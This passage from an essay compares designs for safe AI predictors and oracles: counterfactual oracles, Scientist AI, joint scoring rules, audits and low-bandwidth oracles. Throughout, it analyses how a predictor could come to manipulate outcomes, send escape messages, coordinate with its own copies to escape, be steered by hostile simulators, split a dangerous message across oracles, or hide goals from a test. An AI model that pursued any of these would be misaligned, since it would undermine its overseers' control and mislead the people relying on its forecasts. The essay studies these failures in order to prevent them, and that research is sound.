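Byrnes thought a robot trained to run a factory could plausibly end up with a goal nobody gave it. The robot has to plan ahead, negotiate with suppliers and understand its own condition, so the simplest successful design might combine those abilities with any simple goal, such as turning its camera's pixels white. It would still run the factory well, because doing so would keep it in operation. But a predictor doesn't need to act, so a network that couldn't plan would presumably be simpler and predict just as well. Hubinger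 objected that the abilities prediction does need, such as modeling the world and searching over strategies, might let a network plan with no added complexity. Byrnes tentatively disagreed.

The strength of Byrnes's reply seems to depend on what the oracle predicts. An oracle that forecasts ticket sales has little use for planning, but one that predicts the text of strategy documents has to work out what a competent planner would write. It therefore already has much of what it needs to plan, even if it never does so on its own behalf.

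Such a system could also simulate a person who has plans of their own. Byrnes imagines a predictor that models a person in great detail, including the person's suspicion that they live in a simulation. The simulated person tries to break out, and the calculations that represent the attempt trigger a real row-hammer fault in the computer. Byrnes was mildly optimistic about this too, since a mature AI could learn not to run step-by-step emulations of hostile minds. But Byrnes was discussing a predictor inside a larger AI with its own values and planner, and a bare oracle has no other component to supervise what it simulates.

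### Caring about the next question

The 2017 design is safe from deliberate escape messages only if the oracle ignores later questions. Suppose one possible forecast for tonight's concert adds 0.01 to tonight's loss but makes tomorrow's audience easier to predict, which lowers tomorrow's loss by 0.05. Erasure doesn't stop an oracle that counts both losses from choosing that forecast, because the oracle can't tell whether fans will read tonight's answer, and in nine rounds out of ten they do.

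*Partial Agency* explains why supervised learning gives a network little incentive to make the trade. After tonight's concert, gradient descent corrects the network for the extra 0.01. After tomorrow's, it strengthens whichever parts of the network took advantage of the easy audience, which need not be the parts that created it. Demski compares the parts that only took advantage to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being corrected for it. Over time they grow and the manipulative part shrinks. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by tracking which earlier actions led to later rewards, so it could credit tonight's answer with tomorrow's improvement.

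Demski makes the same argument about Bayesian prediction. If manipulation adds 0.01 to a hypothesis's logarithmic loss each round, then after 1,000 rounds its weight has fallen by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis that benefits from the manipulation without taking the loss. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the forecasts, and the manipulation stops.

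But Demski didn't think this ruled out planners inside the network. Once a capable planner exists, the other parts may be unable to exploit the situations it creates, so all the corrections improve the planner. The planner could also have longer-term goals while answering each training question as if nothing else mattered.

In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter, Ofer, showed that a training method can favor long-term goals even if it evaluates only one episode at a time. In Ofer's example, the method leaves the model unchanged after a success and replaces all its parameters with random ones after a failure. Suppose an ordinary model succeeds in 90% of episodes. A far-sighted model has an 80% chance of succeeding in its first episode, because it uses that episode to make later ones easier, and then succeeds 99% of the time. The ordinary model's chance of lasting 100 episodes without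 being replaced is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. The far-sighted model's chance is 0.8 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 30%. After a long enough run, the remaining model will probably be far-sighted.

Paul Christiano replied that this method isn't really episodic, since it optimizes total performance and in effect ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai had needed to simulate the method mentally to see this, and asked for a quicker test. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, and thought the best approach was to take a worrying property, such as acting to raise future rewards, and ask whether the training method would make models with that property more likely. He also said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward within each episode.

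Dai expected gradient descent to go further and remove any concern for later questions. If some parameter controls how far ahead the network looks, reducing it lowers the loss on the current question, so training would keep reducing it. Hubinger, who called the problem *non-myopia*, was less sure. Some training methods reward non-myopia directly, for example by copying whichever models have done best over many episodes. Others might produce it by accident because far-sighted agents are simpler. Reinforcement learners often plan over many steps within an episode, and the natural extension is to plan past the episode's end. Dai pointed out that a supervised oracle gives only one answer per episode, so it has no multi-step planning to extend. Dai also thought that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general.

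After a correction from Demski, Ofer withdrew part of the argument on 9 November 2019 and no longer thought that it applied to common practical learning algorithms. The same day, a commenter on *Partial Agency* withdrew a similar claim about evolutionary algorithms. The reset method still shows that grading answers one at a time does not ensure that a system will optimize each answer separately. Designers of either version of the oracle should therefore check what determines which models are kept.

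### When parts of a predictor compete

Demski also wrote a parable about an all-purpose forecasting machine called Predict-O-Matic, whose makers argue about what it will do. An intern says that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician answers that, unlike a reinforcement learner, it only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations. An economist compares its insides to a prediction market, in which many small forecasters earn influence by improving on the current forecast.

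That comparison suggests another source of goals. Suppose the market gives an event a 1% chance, and a trader raises the forecast to 99% and then makes the event happen. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader gains ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the market had already put the chance at 99%, nobody could gain more than about 0.01 from making it happen. A trader who can influence events therefore gains most by causing events that nobody else expects. Parts of a network that competed in the same way could be rewarded for making the world less predictable, whereas a score maximizer makes the bank more predictable.

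Demski called this a speculative conjecture, and meant the story's ending to suggest that none of the characters was right. The free-rider argument also counts against it, because corrections after a surprise benefit every part that predicted it, including parts that did nothing to cause it. In erased rounds, a part can't benefit by causing a surprise through the forecast, because nobody reads the forecast. The conjecture is more of a concern for predictors that learn from rounds in which people read their answers.

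### Judging an answer by what comes after it

Byrnes worried in 2019 that a self-supervised learner could start choosing its answers for their effects through faulty reasoning, without any planner. Suppose users ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. The learner generates possible continuations of the text and picks the most plausible one. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the hematite continuation seems more plausible as a whole, so the learner answers "hematite".

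Suppose the sentence alone makes pyrite 60% likely and hematite 40%. The learner generates one typical article to follow each answer. It gives the pyrite article a probability of 1% and the hematite article 4%, because the hematite article is clearer and so easier to predict. Multiplying each answer's probability by its article's gives 0.006 for pyrite and 0.016 for hematite. The learner therefore raises its probability for hematite from 40% to 73%, in effect choosing the answer that leads to data it can predict more easily.

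The mistake is to count only one article for each answer. Some article will follow either answer, so the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles add up to 1, as do those of the hematite articles. Counting them all leaves the original probabilities of 60% and 40% unchanged. Byrnes accepted that the reasoning was illogical but thought a system that compared a handful of imagined stories might still reason that way.

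A commenter replied that gradient descent would not reinforce the mistake. If a system predicts that the European Union will pass a law about potatoes and the actual word is "corn", training makes "corn" more likely, even if "potatoes" would have made the next paragraph easier to predict. Byrnes was concerned that because looking ahead often helps a system guess the next word, training could strengthen that habit in general, which would then occasionally produce a manipulative answer as a side effect.

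By 2021 Byrnes took a milder view. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* lists the problem among many possible reasoning errors. People make this error when they reject a claim because its consequences sound bizarre, instead of concluding that the consequences are likelier than they thought. Byrnes expected such errors to be most common early in training and to fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking. The stakes had also changed, since in 2019 Byrnes wanted an iron-clad guarantee that a pure predictor would never manipulate anyone, and by 2021 the predictor was only one component of a larger AI.

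This error largely disappears if the learner assumes erasure. If nobody reads the answer, nobody chooses articles to match it, so the same text follows whether the hidden answer was pyrite or hematite. The learner then multiplies 60% and 40% by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Armstrong's condition covers only the next observation, so it needs a small extension here to require that all the later data be independent of the answer too. A predictor trained on old records without assuming erasure lacks this protection. A reward-based oracle would also lack it if it used the same faulty method to estimate what people will do with its answers in rounds that count.

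Dai also lists the danger that an oracle unable to predict a person exactly may instead approximate them with a human-like agent whose values aren't human. An oracle asked for next year's safety research might then produce competent writing that serves the wrong aims. This could happen whether the oracle was trained with a reward or a loss, since either would train it to match the person's work.

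### Correct predictions of a hostile source

Even a perfect reasoner can give a harmful answer if it expects someone hostile to control the outcome it predicts. In one version, which Dai called "Reward Takeover on Real Earth", an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government might seize the checker between the question and the grading and decide what it records.

Suppose users ask an oracle for a safety paper that someone will write next year if the oracle's answer stays hidden. The oracle assigns a 5% chance that a hostile AI will control the record by then and enter one particular message. Otherwise people will write the paper as usual, but so many papers are possible that none has even a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing word for word. A system rewarded for an exact match should output the hostile message every time, because it is by far the most likely text. A sequence predictor that draws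 a text at random in proportion to its probability outputs the message one time in 20, so dropping the reward reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The same 5% chance does less harm to a yes-or-no forecast. If the forecast for a sell-out would otherwise be 50%, and the hostile AI would record a sell-out, the forecast rises to 52.5%.

In Dai's other version, "Benign Induction", the oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that the people running it will change its training signal at a moment they choose. The oracle in the real world reasons the same way and gives the answer the simulators want.

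This idea comes from an argument by Christiano about the *Solomonoff prior*, an idealized starting point for prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the prior includes every program that prints a string without any input, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict the next observation, one keeps the programs whose output matches the record so far and averages their predictions.

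Some short programs might simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in one of them. If these beings realized that people elsewhere make important decisions with the prior, they could arrange for their universe to output a copy of those people's data up to a decisive moment, followed by something that serves their own ends. Because the copy is perfect until then, no past observation counts against it. Its influence depends on its length compared with the honest program's. For the concert, the honest program says 50% and the hostile one says 100%:

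| Length of the hostile program | Its share of the weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The hostile program could be shorter because an honest program has to specify our universe and where to find the venue's records. The simulators can search for places where important decisions depend on a prediction, so their program may need less information to single out the right data.

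Erasure does not prevent this. The hostile program can predict what will follow the message *e* as easily as what will follow a published answer. It can also satisfy the independence condition, because the observation it prints doesn't depend on the oracle's hidden forecast. The oracle correctly reports P(oₙ | hₙ₋₁ e), but it calculates that probability from a starting point that hostile beings influence. Exact Bayesian conditioning, which seemed to avoid a loss function most completely, is the method most directly exposed. A reward maximizer using the same probabilities would be equally exposed, but a table of counts would not be, because it has no hypotheses about simulators.

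Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the argument. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Solomonoff induction makes predictions as if it weren't running on a computer, though anything that predicts our universe must be part of it. The essay treats this as a mistake that hostile agents might exploit, but expresses many reservations about whether they could. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the simulators would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, with much less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply there is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. Rival simulators would also try to steer the predictions toward different observations, and it isn't clear who would prevail.

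No actual oracle will run every possible program, so this problem would matter little if it depended on the details of the Solomonoff prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that it doesn't, and that a more general argument can replace the part about the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the general danger "anthropic capture", in which a predictor believes that its data come from a simulation, so whoever runs the simulation can steer it. For this to happen, a language model would have to take seriously the possibility that its data are simulated and work out what the simulators want. Both seem far-fetched for a ticket forecaster, but less so for a system that can predict years of scientific research.

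### An oracle that reasons about its copies

An oracle that minimizes loss only on its present question might still act strangely if it is unsure which copy of itself it is. A commenter on Dai's post imagined an oracle that causes people to run many "luckier" copies of it, which almost always achieve the lowest possible loss, for example by finding the correct answer already stored in memory. The copies matter to the oracle only because it might be one of them. Suppose honest forecasting has an expected loss of 0.25, and the oracle can bring about 99 copies that each have a loss of zero. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 100 oracles, its expected loss falls to about 0.0025.

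If this happened during training, it would be discouraged, because the original's worse answer would bring a larger correction. The commenter accepted that the problem was therefore one of inner alignment. The problem affects the reward version most directly, since that version is supposed to choose the answer with the best expected result. A predictor that only reports a conditional probability doesn't compare the expected results of different answers, so it would have this problem only if it contained a planner.

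Copies at different times cause a related problem. An agent using *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice causes, while one using *evidential decision theory* also considers what the choice reveals. *Partial Agency* describes evidential decision theory as recognizing more channels of influence. One such channel runs between an oracle and its earlier copies. Suppose that, in the 2017 design with a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, a freed oracle would give all later oracles a reward of 1, and an oracle can't tell while answering whether this has already happened. If it decides to send the escape message, its earlier copies probably decided the same, and people almost certainly read one of their messages. An evidential reasoner therefore expects a reward close to 1 from sending the message, compared with 0.008 for an honest answer, even though the reward is still episodic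 and the operators still shut the oracle down before anyone reads its answer. A causal reasoner would treat what earlier copies did as already settled, so for it the message would still be worth only 0.001.

To coordinate in this way, an oracle must recognize its copies as copies. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) describes a predictor whose model of the world includes a Predict-O-Matic. Like the oracle that didn't recognize itself as the computer in the venue's basement, this predictor could model everything about the machine except the fact that the predictor is that machine. It would then have no reason to treat the machine's choices as its own.

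### Testing for goals

The forecasting models of 2026 offer little evidence about whether prediction alone produces goals. All four projects that trained language models on forecasting questions used reinforcement learning, as did the researchers whose model took shortcuts when comparing research ideas. A goal in one of these models could have come from the rewards rather than from learning to predict text.

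A more direct test would use a base model that has had no reinforcement learning. Researchers could give it pairs of questions in which a slightly worse first answer makes the second question easier, and tell the model about this effect. In a control group, the first answer would have no effect on the second question. A model that optimizes only for accuracy on the current question should answer the first question the same way in both groups. If the model gave a less accurate first answer to make the second question easier in one pair out of a thousand, 3,000 pairs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

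If the model passed the test, that would be evidence against a general habit of looking ahead, but not against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model that recognized the test would answer honestly. A pass would also be weak evidence about stronger models that could find opportunities the researchers hadn't thought of. A failure would be hard to interpret too, because a base model continues whatever kind of text it seems to be reading. A prompt that describes an AI with a chance to manipulate its own questions may lead it to predict what a scheming AI in a story would do. To distinguish this from real scheming, researchers would have to present the same opportunity in many unrelated settings, such as weather tables and sales records, and see whether the model still took it.

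## Designs for a safe predictor compared

Researchers can test a model for goals only after training it. Designers can also try to keep goals out of a predictor from the start, or they can change what its score rewards, accepting that it will try to maximize that score.

The most detailed plan for building a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, a project of the nonprofit LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes much of the flattery in current AI assistants to training them to please people, which trains them to choose answers for their effects. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, only estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never trained to act in the world.

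### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues give the Predictor a target that exists before anyone asks it a question. They start from a prior *P₀*, which favors causal models with short descriptions, and a fixed dataset *Dₙ* of *n* observations. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, the correct answer is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

A neural network can only approximate this posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data are poor.

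Most available data consist of things people have said, many of them false or self-serving. A language model that learns to continue such text also learns to imitate the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues therefore label every record as either a fact or a *communication act*. Measurements, computed results and proofs count as facts. They record almost everything else as a statement that a certain source said something at a certain time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so but leaves open whether the product is safe.

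Suppose half of a venue's concerts sell out. The promoter announces a sell-out after 90% of those concerts, but also after 30% of the others, so the chance of an announcement is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. After an announcement, the chance that the concert sold out is 0.45/0.60 = 75%. A model that imitated the promoter would write "sold out" 60% of the time. The Predictor should give 60% when asked whether the promoter will announce a sell-out, and 50% when asked whether the concert will sell out.

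On many subjects, the dataset will contain claims but hardly any verified facts. To learn about the facts, the Predictor uses a second model, the *Explainer*, to generate unrecorded statements that might account for a record. For any record of someone claiming *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among these statements. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and training corrects those estimates according to how well they explain the records.

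Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to be good explanations because one fact can explain claims that many people make in different places and languages. They treat this as an assumption to test experimentally. Errors that nearly everyone shares would be a hard test, since "everyone believes *x*" may explain the claims just as well as "*x* is true" does.

### Training that ignores consequences

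The paper bans rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers, and calls this *consequence-invariant training*. Using a fixed dataset prevents much of this feedback. If the venue publishes the Predictor's forecasts, the resulting ticket sales don't affect the current round of training. Those sales and a record of what the venue published can later be added to a larger dataset for training a new Predictor, as in Byrnes's last remedy for the stock ticker.

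Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine exchanging future outcomes in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, for example by turning every future coin toss from heads to tails and vice versa. If *Q* is a predictor, let *σQ* be the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the exchanged version. A loss *J* is consequence-invariant if

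J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such exchange *σ*. A loss that gave a bonus for bringing about heads would fail, because the exchange would turn the bonus into one for tails. The updates during training have to pass a similar test. The paper proves that the posterior itself is unaffected by these exchanges.

One of its examples is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step, where publishing a high probability of "up" makes "up" more likely. Positive and negative numbers are mirror images in this world. If an invariant predictor's forecasts pull the number towards +10 from one position, they must pull it equally hard towards −10 from the mirror-image position, so the predictor can't steer the number to +10 from everywhere. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

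### Asking what an answer will do

A counterfactual oracle has to answer as though nobody will read its forecast. The Predictor can also forecast what happens when people do. Bengio and colleagues model a released answer as an intervention, written do(·), so that printing 80% doesn't count as evidence that the band is popular. The venue could ask:

- What is the chance of a sell-out if we publish nothing? (50%)
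- What is the chance if we publish 50%? (56%)
- What is the chance if we publish 60%? (60%)

The counterfactual oracle's answer is the first of these. None of the questions is circular, because each one specifies what the venue publishes.

The circularity returns when someone has to choose a forecast to release. That job belongs to the *scaffold*, ordinary code outside the Predictor. It looks for a self-confirming forecast *q*:

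q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

For the bank with three self-confirming forecasts, the scaffold finds 10%, 60% and 90%. It has to choose among them by explicit rules that people have audited. One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, in which case the newspaper would print 10%.

That choice influences what the depositors do, and somebody had to decide that a surviving bank is better than a failed one. The design therefore still uses a preference about the world, but keeps it in code that people can read and change.

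If no self-confirming forecast exists, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. In the pandemic example, that is 50%. Policymakers then impose no distancing, infections are certain to be high, and the forecast is off by 50 percentage points. A forecast just above 50% would be almost equally inaccurate but would prevent the outbreak, so minimizing error alone would be a poor rule.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90% would raise it to 90%. The log-odds would rise from −1.39 to 2.20, an increase of about 3.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold that forecast. Publishing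 a forecast of 10% would lower the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it.

The same check can apply to another AI's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt a service or create a new weakness. They regard this check as one layer of protection, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring.

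### A bound on dangerous predictors

Consequence-invariant training doesn't guarantee a harmless network, because a network could acquire bad habits by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, judged by the posterior *Pₙ*. Training involves randomness, so it could produce many different predictors. They prove that at every step of training

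probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss. *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one band when the networks are randomly initialized. *C_bad* is an upper bound on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

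The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C_bad* times its initial share, and that initial share is at most *R_shell*. An average over the bands can't exceed the largest value, so it is at most *C_bad* times *R_shell*. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the argument for safety rests on reasons for thinking both are small.

For *R_shell*, the reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each. For that harm to happen, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

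They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration does. A network that failed to recognize slow manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such networks could be close to 1%. A network with a hidden plan would coordinate its own mistakes. *R_shell* therefore depends partly on how common planners are among accurate networks, a point on which Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed. Drawing random networks won't settle this, since hardly any would be accurate.

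The case for a small *C_bad* relies on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a predictor for its effects, it doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident, for example if gradient descent happened to reach dangerous networks more easily.

The safety case also needs a neutral prior and dataset, and a guardrail that would be adequate even with the exact posterior. Releases that are each acceptable alone can together create an unacceptable risk. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and these increases added up, the probability of the disaster would rise from 1% to about 60%.

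Experiments could refute the claim that *R_shell* is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on the claim about *C_bad*. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so using it becomes as safe as using the posterior. This result gives no protection against a dangerous network that appears before the Predictor gets close to the posterior.

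Bengio and colleagues leave several problems outside their result:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- people who use accurate predictions to do harm
- a prior or dataset that someone has manipulated, and questions written to trick the system
- AI agents built around the Predictor
- several Predictors that affect one another, like the two forecasting firms
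- knowledge that the network has but can't express in words, which they address only in part

They do respond to the worry that a hostile agent might dominate the posterior. They argue that the Explainer should reveal such a hypothesis, and that a posterior that gives substantial weight to a hostile agent should also predict the harm it would do, which would trigger the guardrail. This reply is less convincing for the simulators who might exploit the Solomonoff prior, because their program could also print a reassuring answer to the question about harm.

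### Scientist AI or erasure

Erasure protects training by grading only answers that nobody reads, while Scientist AI does so by grading the Predictor against data that its answers can't alter. A counterfactual oracle gives the venue only the 50% figure, whereas the Predictor could also help the manager decide what to publish.

This flexibility takes a lot of preparation. The venue needs only a random number generator and a sealed store to start erasing forecasts. Scientist AI needs a way to label a huge collection of text correctly, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the labeling must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. They also say that the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train a new one.

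Erasure could help with one part of this by showing the Predictor how people react when the venue publishes nothing. The guardrail will sometimes withhold a forecast, but it does so when it predicts harm, so those cases are as unrepresentative as the untreated patients in the pre-eclampsia records. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding simple artificial cases in which predictions affect their own outcomes, and withholding a few forecasts at random would supply real cases.

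### Making forecasters compete

If developers end up with a forecaster that chooses its answers by their expected score, ordinary scoring rules reward it for influencing the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the score but makes forecasters compete for it.

Hudson's main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A score maximizer predicts exactly 70%, so the patients who most need extra care don't get it. The expected squared error of this prediction is 0.13, whereas any higher prediction would trigger the care and have an error of at least 0.41.

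The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. Once the decision is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the patient, so the forecaster no longer needs to find a self-confirming answer. But it can now reduce its expected error by giving a false forecast for one option so that the hospital rejects that option. If it forecasts a 90% risk without extra care and a 95% risk with it, the hospital withholds the care and never tests the second figure. The forecaster's expected error is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 if both forecasts had been accurate and the patient had received the care.

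Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this with a single forecaster. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. Designers could get around this limit by rewarding the forecaster more when patients survive, but they would then have to build their values into the reward.

Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so the adjusted scores always add up to zero. If all the forecasters are honest, each gets zero whether or not the patient receives extra care, so none gains by steering the hospital.

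The hospital also has to believe the more favorable forecast for each option. If a lying forecaster says 95% for extra care and an honest one says 20%, the patient gets the care. The liar's expected error is 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the honest one wins by 0.56. Even if both planned to lie, each would do better by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it, and that among symmetric rules only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

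The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that an uninformed rival always predicts 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. An informed forecaster then beats it by 0.16 if the patient gets no extra care, but by only 0.09 if the patient does. By exaggerating the risk of extra care, the informed forecaster can make the two options look equally good, at 50% each. The manipulation succeeds if the hospital then chooses the cheaper option.

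The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster could still affect what the diner orders, and therefore how the meal turns out. The decision maker can handle a long list by comparing one half with the other and repeating, so a thousand actions need about ten comparisons. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable, because the basic method gives forecasters no reason to lie about them but no strong reason to be accurate either.

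If there are two forecasters and the preferences are reasonably consistent, the decision maker can average the forecasts instead of using the more favorable one. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. An earlier version, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), shows that averaging still works if the decision maker occasionally leaves out a randomly chosen forecaster.

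For training, the rival can be a frozen copy of the same network. In the concert example, a change in sales affects the copy's loss and the network's own loss equally. Subtracting one loss from the other therefore cancels the term that ordinary training leaves out, and the forecast settles at 60%. Without separate forecasts for each action, competition makes a score maximizer behave like a fitted predictor but doesn't make its forecast counterfactual.

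Hudson tested the method in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training take account of the forecasts' effect on the user. Without competition, the network became the most accurate about whichever action the user took, because it steered the user towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all eight actions and the user's results both kept improving.

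A second experiment started from networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the influence from training. Hudson also made two slightly different versions of the same network by randomly switching off some of its units. Competition between these versions removed the manipulation faster and more completely, which suggests that small disagreements needn't ruin the method. However, the simulated world is very simple, and a network trained this way could still fail to pursue the score it was trained on.

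### A fixed salary and audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the score. For example, when a bank publishes a false figure, investigators can demand its documents and fine it. Chan assumes that the chance of getting caught grows with the distance between the forecast and the truth.

In one of Chan's models, a forecast moves the probability of an event part of the way towards the forecasted value. The second concert from the discussion of leaks, which sells out 60% of the time without a forecast, fits this model. Without audits, a forecaster who maximizes the squared-error score again announces 80%. If an audit catches a false forecast with a probability equal to the square of its distance from 60%, a fine of 1, in the same units as the score, lowers the best announcement to 63.3%, and a fine of 5 lowers it to 60.8%.

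No fine of this kind brings the forecast to 60%. Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, however large the fine, the forecaster gains from at least a slight misreport unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Near the truth, the risk of a fine is too small to outweigh the benefit of pushing the outcome.

The remedy is to give the forecaster the same reward whatever happens, instead of rewarding accuracy. Only the expected penalty then depends on the forecast, and a truthful forecast minimizes it. This is like employing an expert on a fixed salary and firing them for dishonesty.

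However, the auditor needs some way to recognize the truth, and Chan acknowledges that the model assumes this knowledge. Chan also doesn't know how to fine an algorithm. For a neural network, an auditor might compare its answer with an estimate read from its internal activity, if researchers could find one reliably. Chan's model also assumes that the unread and self-confirming forecasts are equal. In the original concert example they are 50% and 60%, so the auditor would first have to decide which one counts as honest.

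### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. At the extreme, it can answer only "yes" or "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. To permit a wider range of answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages.

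The restriction prevents escape messages but not harmful forecasts. Suppose the newspaper asks whether there will be a run on the bank and rewards the oracle for being right. Suppose also that depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as 0%. By the earlier formula, "yes" is right 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9% of the time, so the oracle says "yes" and probably starts a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend top-answer-preserving questions for this design.

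This oracle needs a reward more than the counterfactual ones do. In one example, funders ask it which research project to fund. They pay for the project it names and for another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. There is no record of which project was the right answer, so a predictor has nothing to copy. The only feedback is a grade for the answer the oracle gave. That grade can even be a matter of opinion, so people can ask for something they would recognize but can't define.

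Every round provides feedback because the funders act on the named project. In the counterfactual version with a million projects, only about one in 500,000 erased rounds does. But naming one of a million projects conveys about 20 bits, enough for a short message, so the funders would have to be sure that no project name on the list could do harm by itself.

Several oracles can together get around the limit on message length. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, each oracle can choose among 32 answers, but two answers read together allow 1,024 combinations. The oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message if both expected to gain from their release. To prevent this, users have to check and reward one answer before asking for the next. Each oracle must also care only about its current question, or it could spread a message over several answers on its own.

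### The designs side by side

| Design | What it optimizes | World it describes | What people must trust | Main cost | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle with a reward | Its score in erased rounds | Nobody reads the answer | The hiding, the checker, and a goal limited to one question | Lost answers and slow feedback | Risks people want to prevent, and events that don't react to forecasts |
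| Counterfactual sequence predictor | A prediction loss during training, nothing when answering | Nobody reads the answer | The hiding, and that training produced a plain predictor | Lost answers and little relevant data | The same, especially when users want full probabilities |
| Scientist AI | Closeness to the posterior during training, nothing when answering | Whichever one the question specifies | The prior, the labeling, the outside code, and small values of *C_bad* and *R_shell* | Labeling the data and training a new model | Effects of actions and published answers |
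| Joint scoring rules | Accuracy compared with a rival's | The one that follows each possible action | Equally informed forecasters and a complete list of actions | Several forecasts for every decision | Choices between known options |
| Audits with fixed pay | The smallest expected fine | Whichever one the auditor treats as the truth | An auditor who can recognize a false report | Regular investigations | Forecasts by human experts |
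| Low-bandwidth oracle | Its reward after people act on the answer | People read the answer | The list, and a goal limited to one question | Very little information per answer | Choices whose best answer survives publication |
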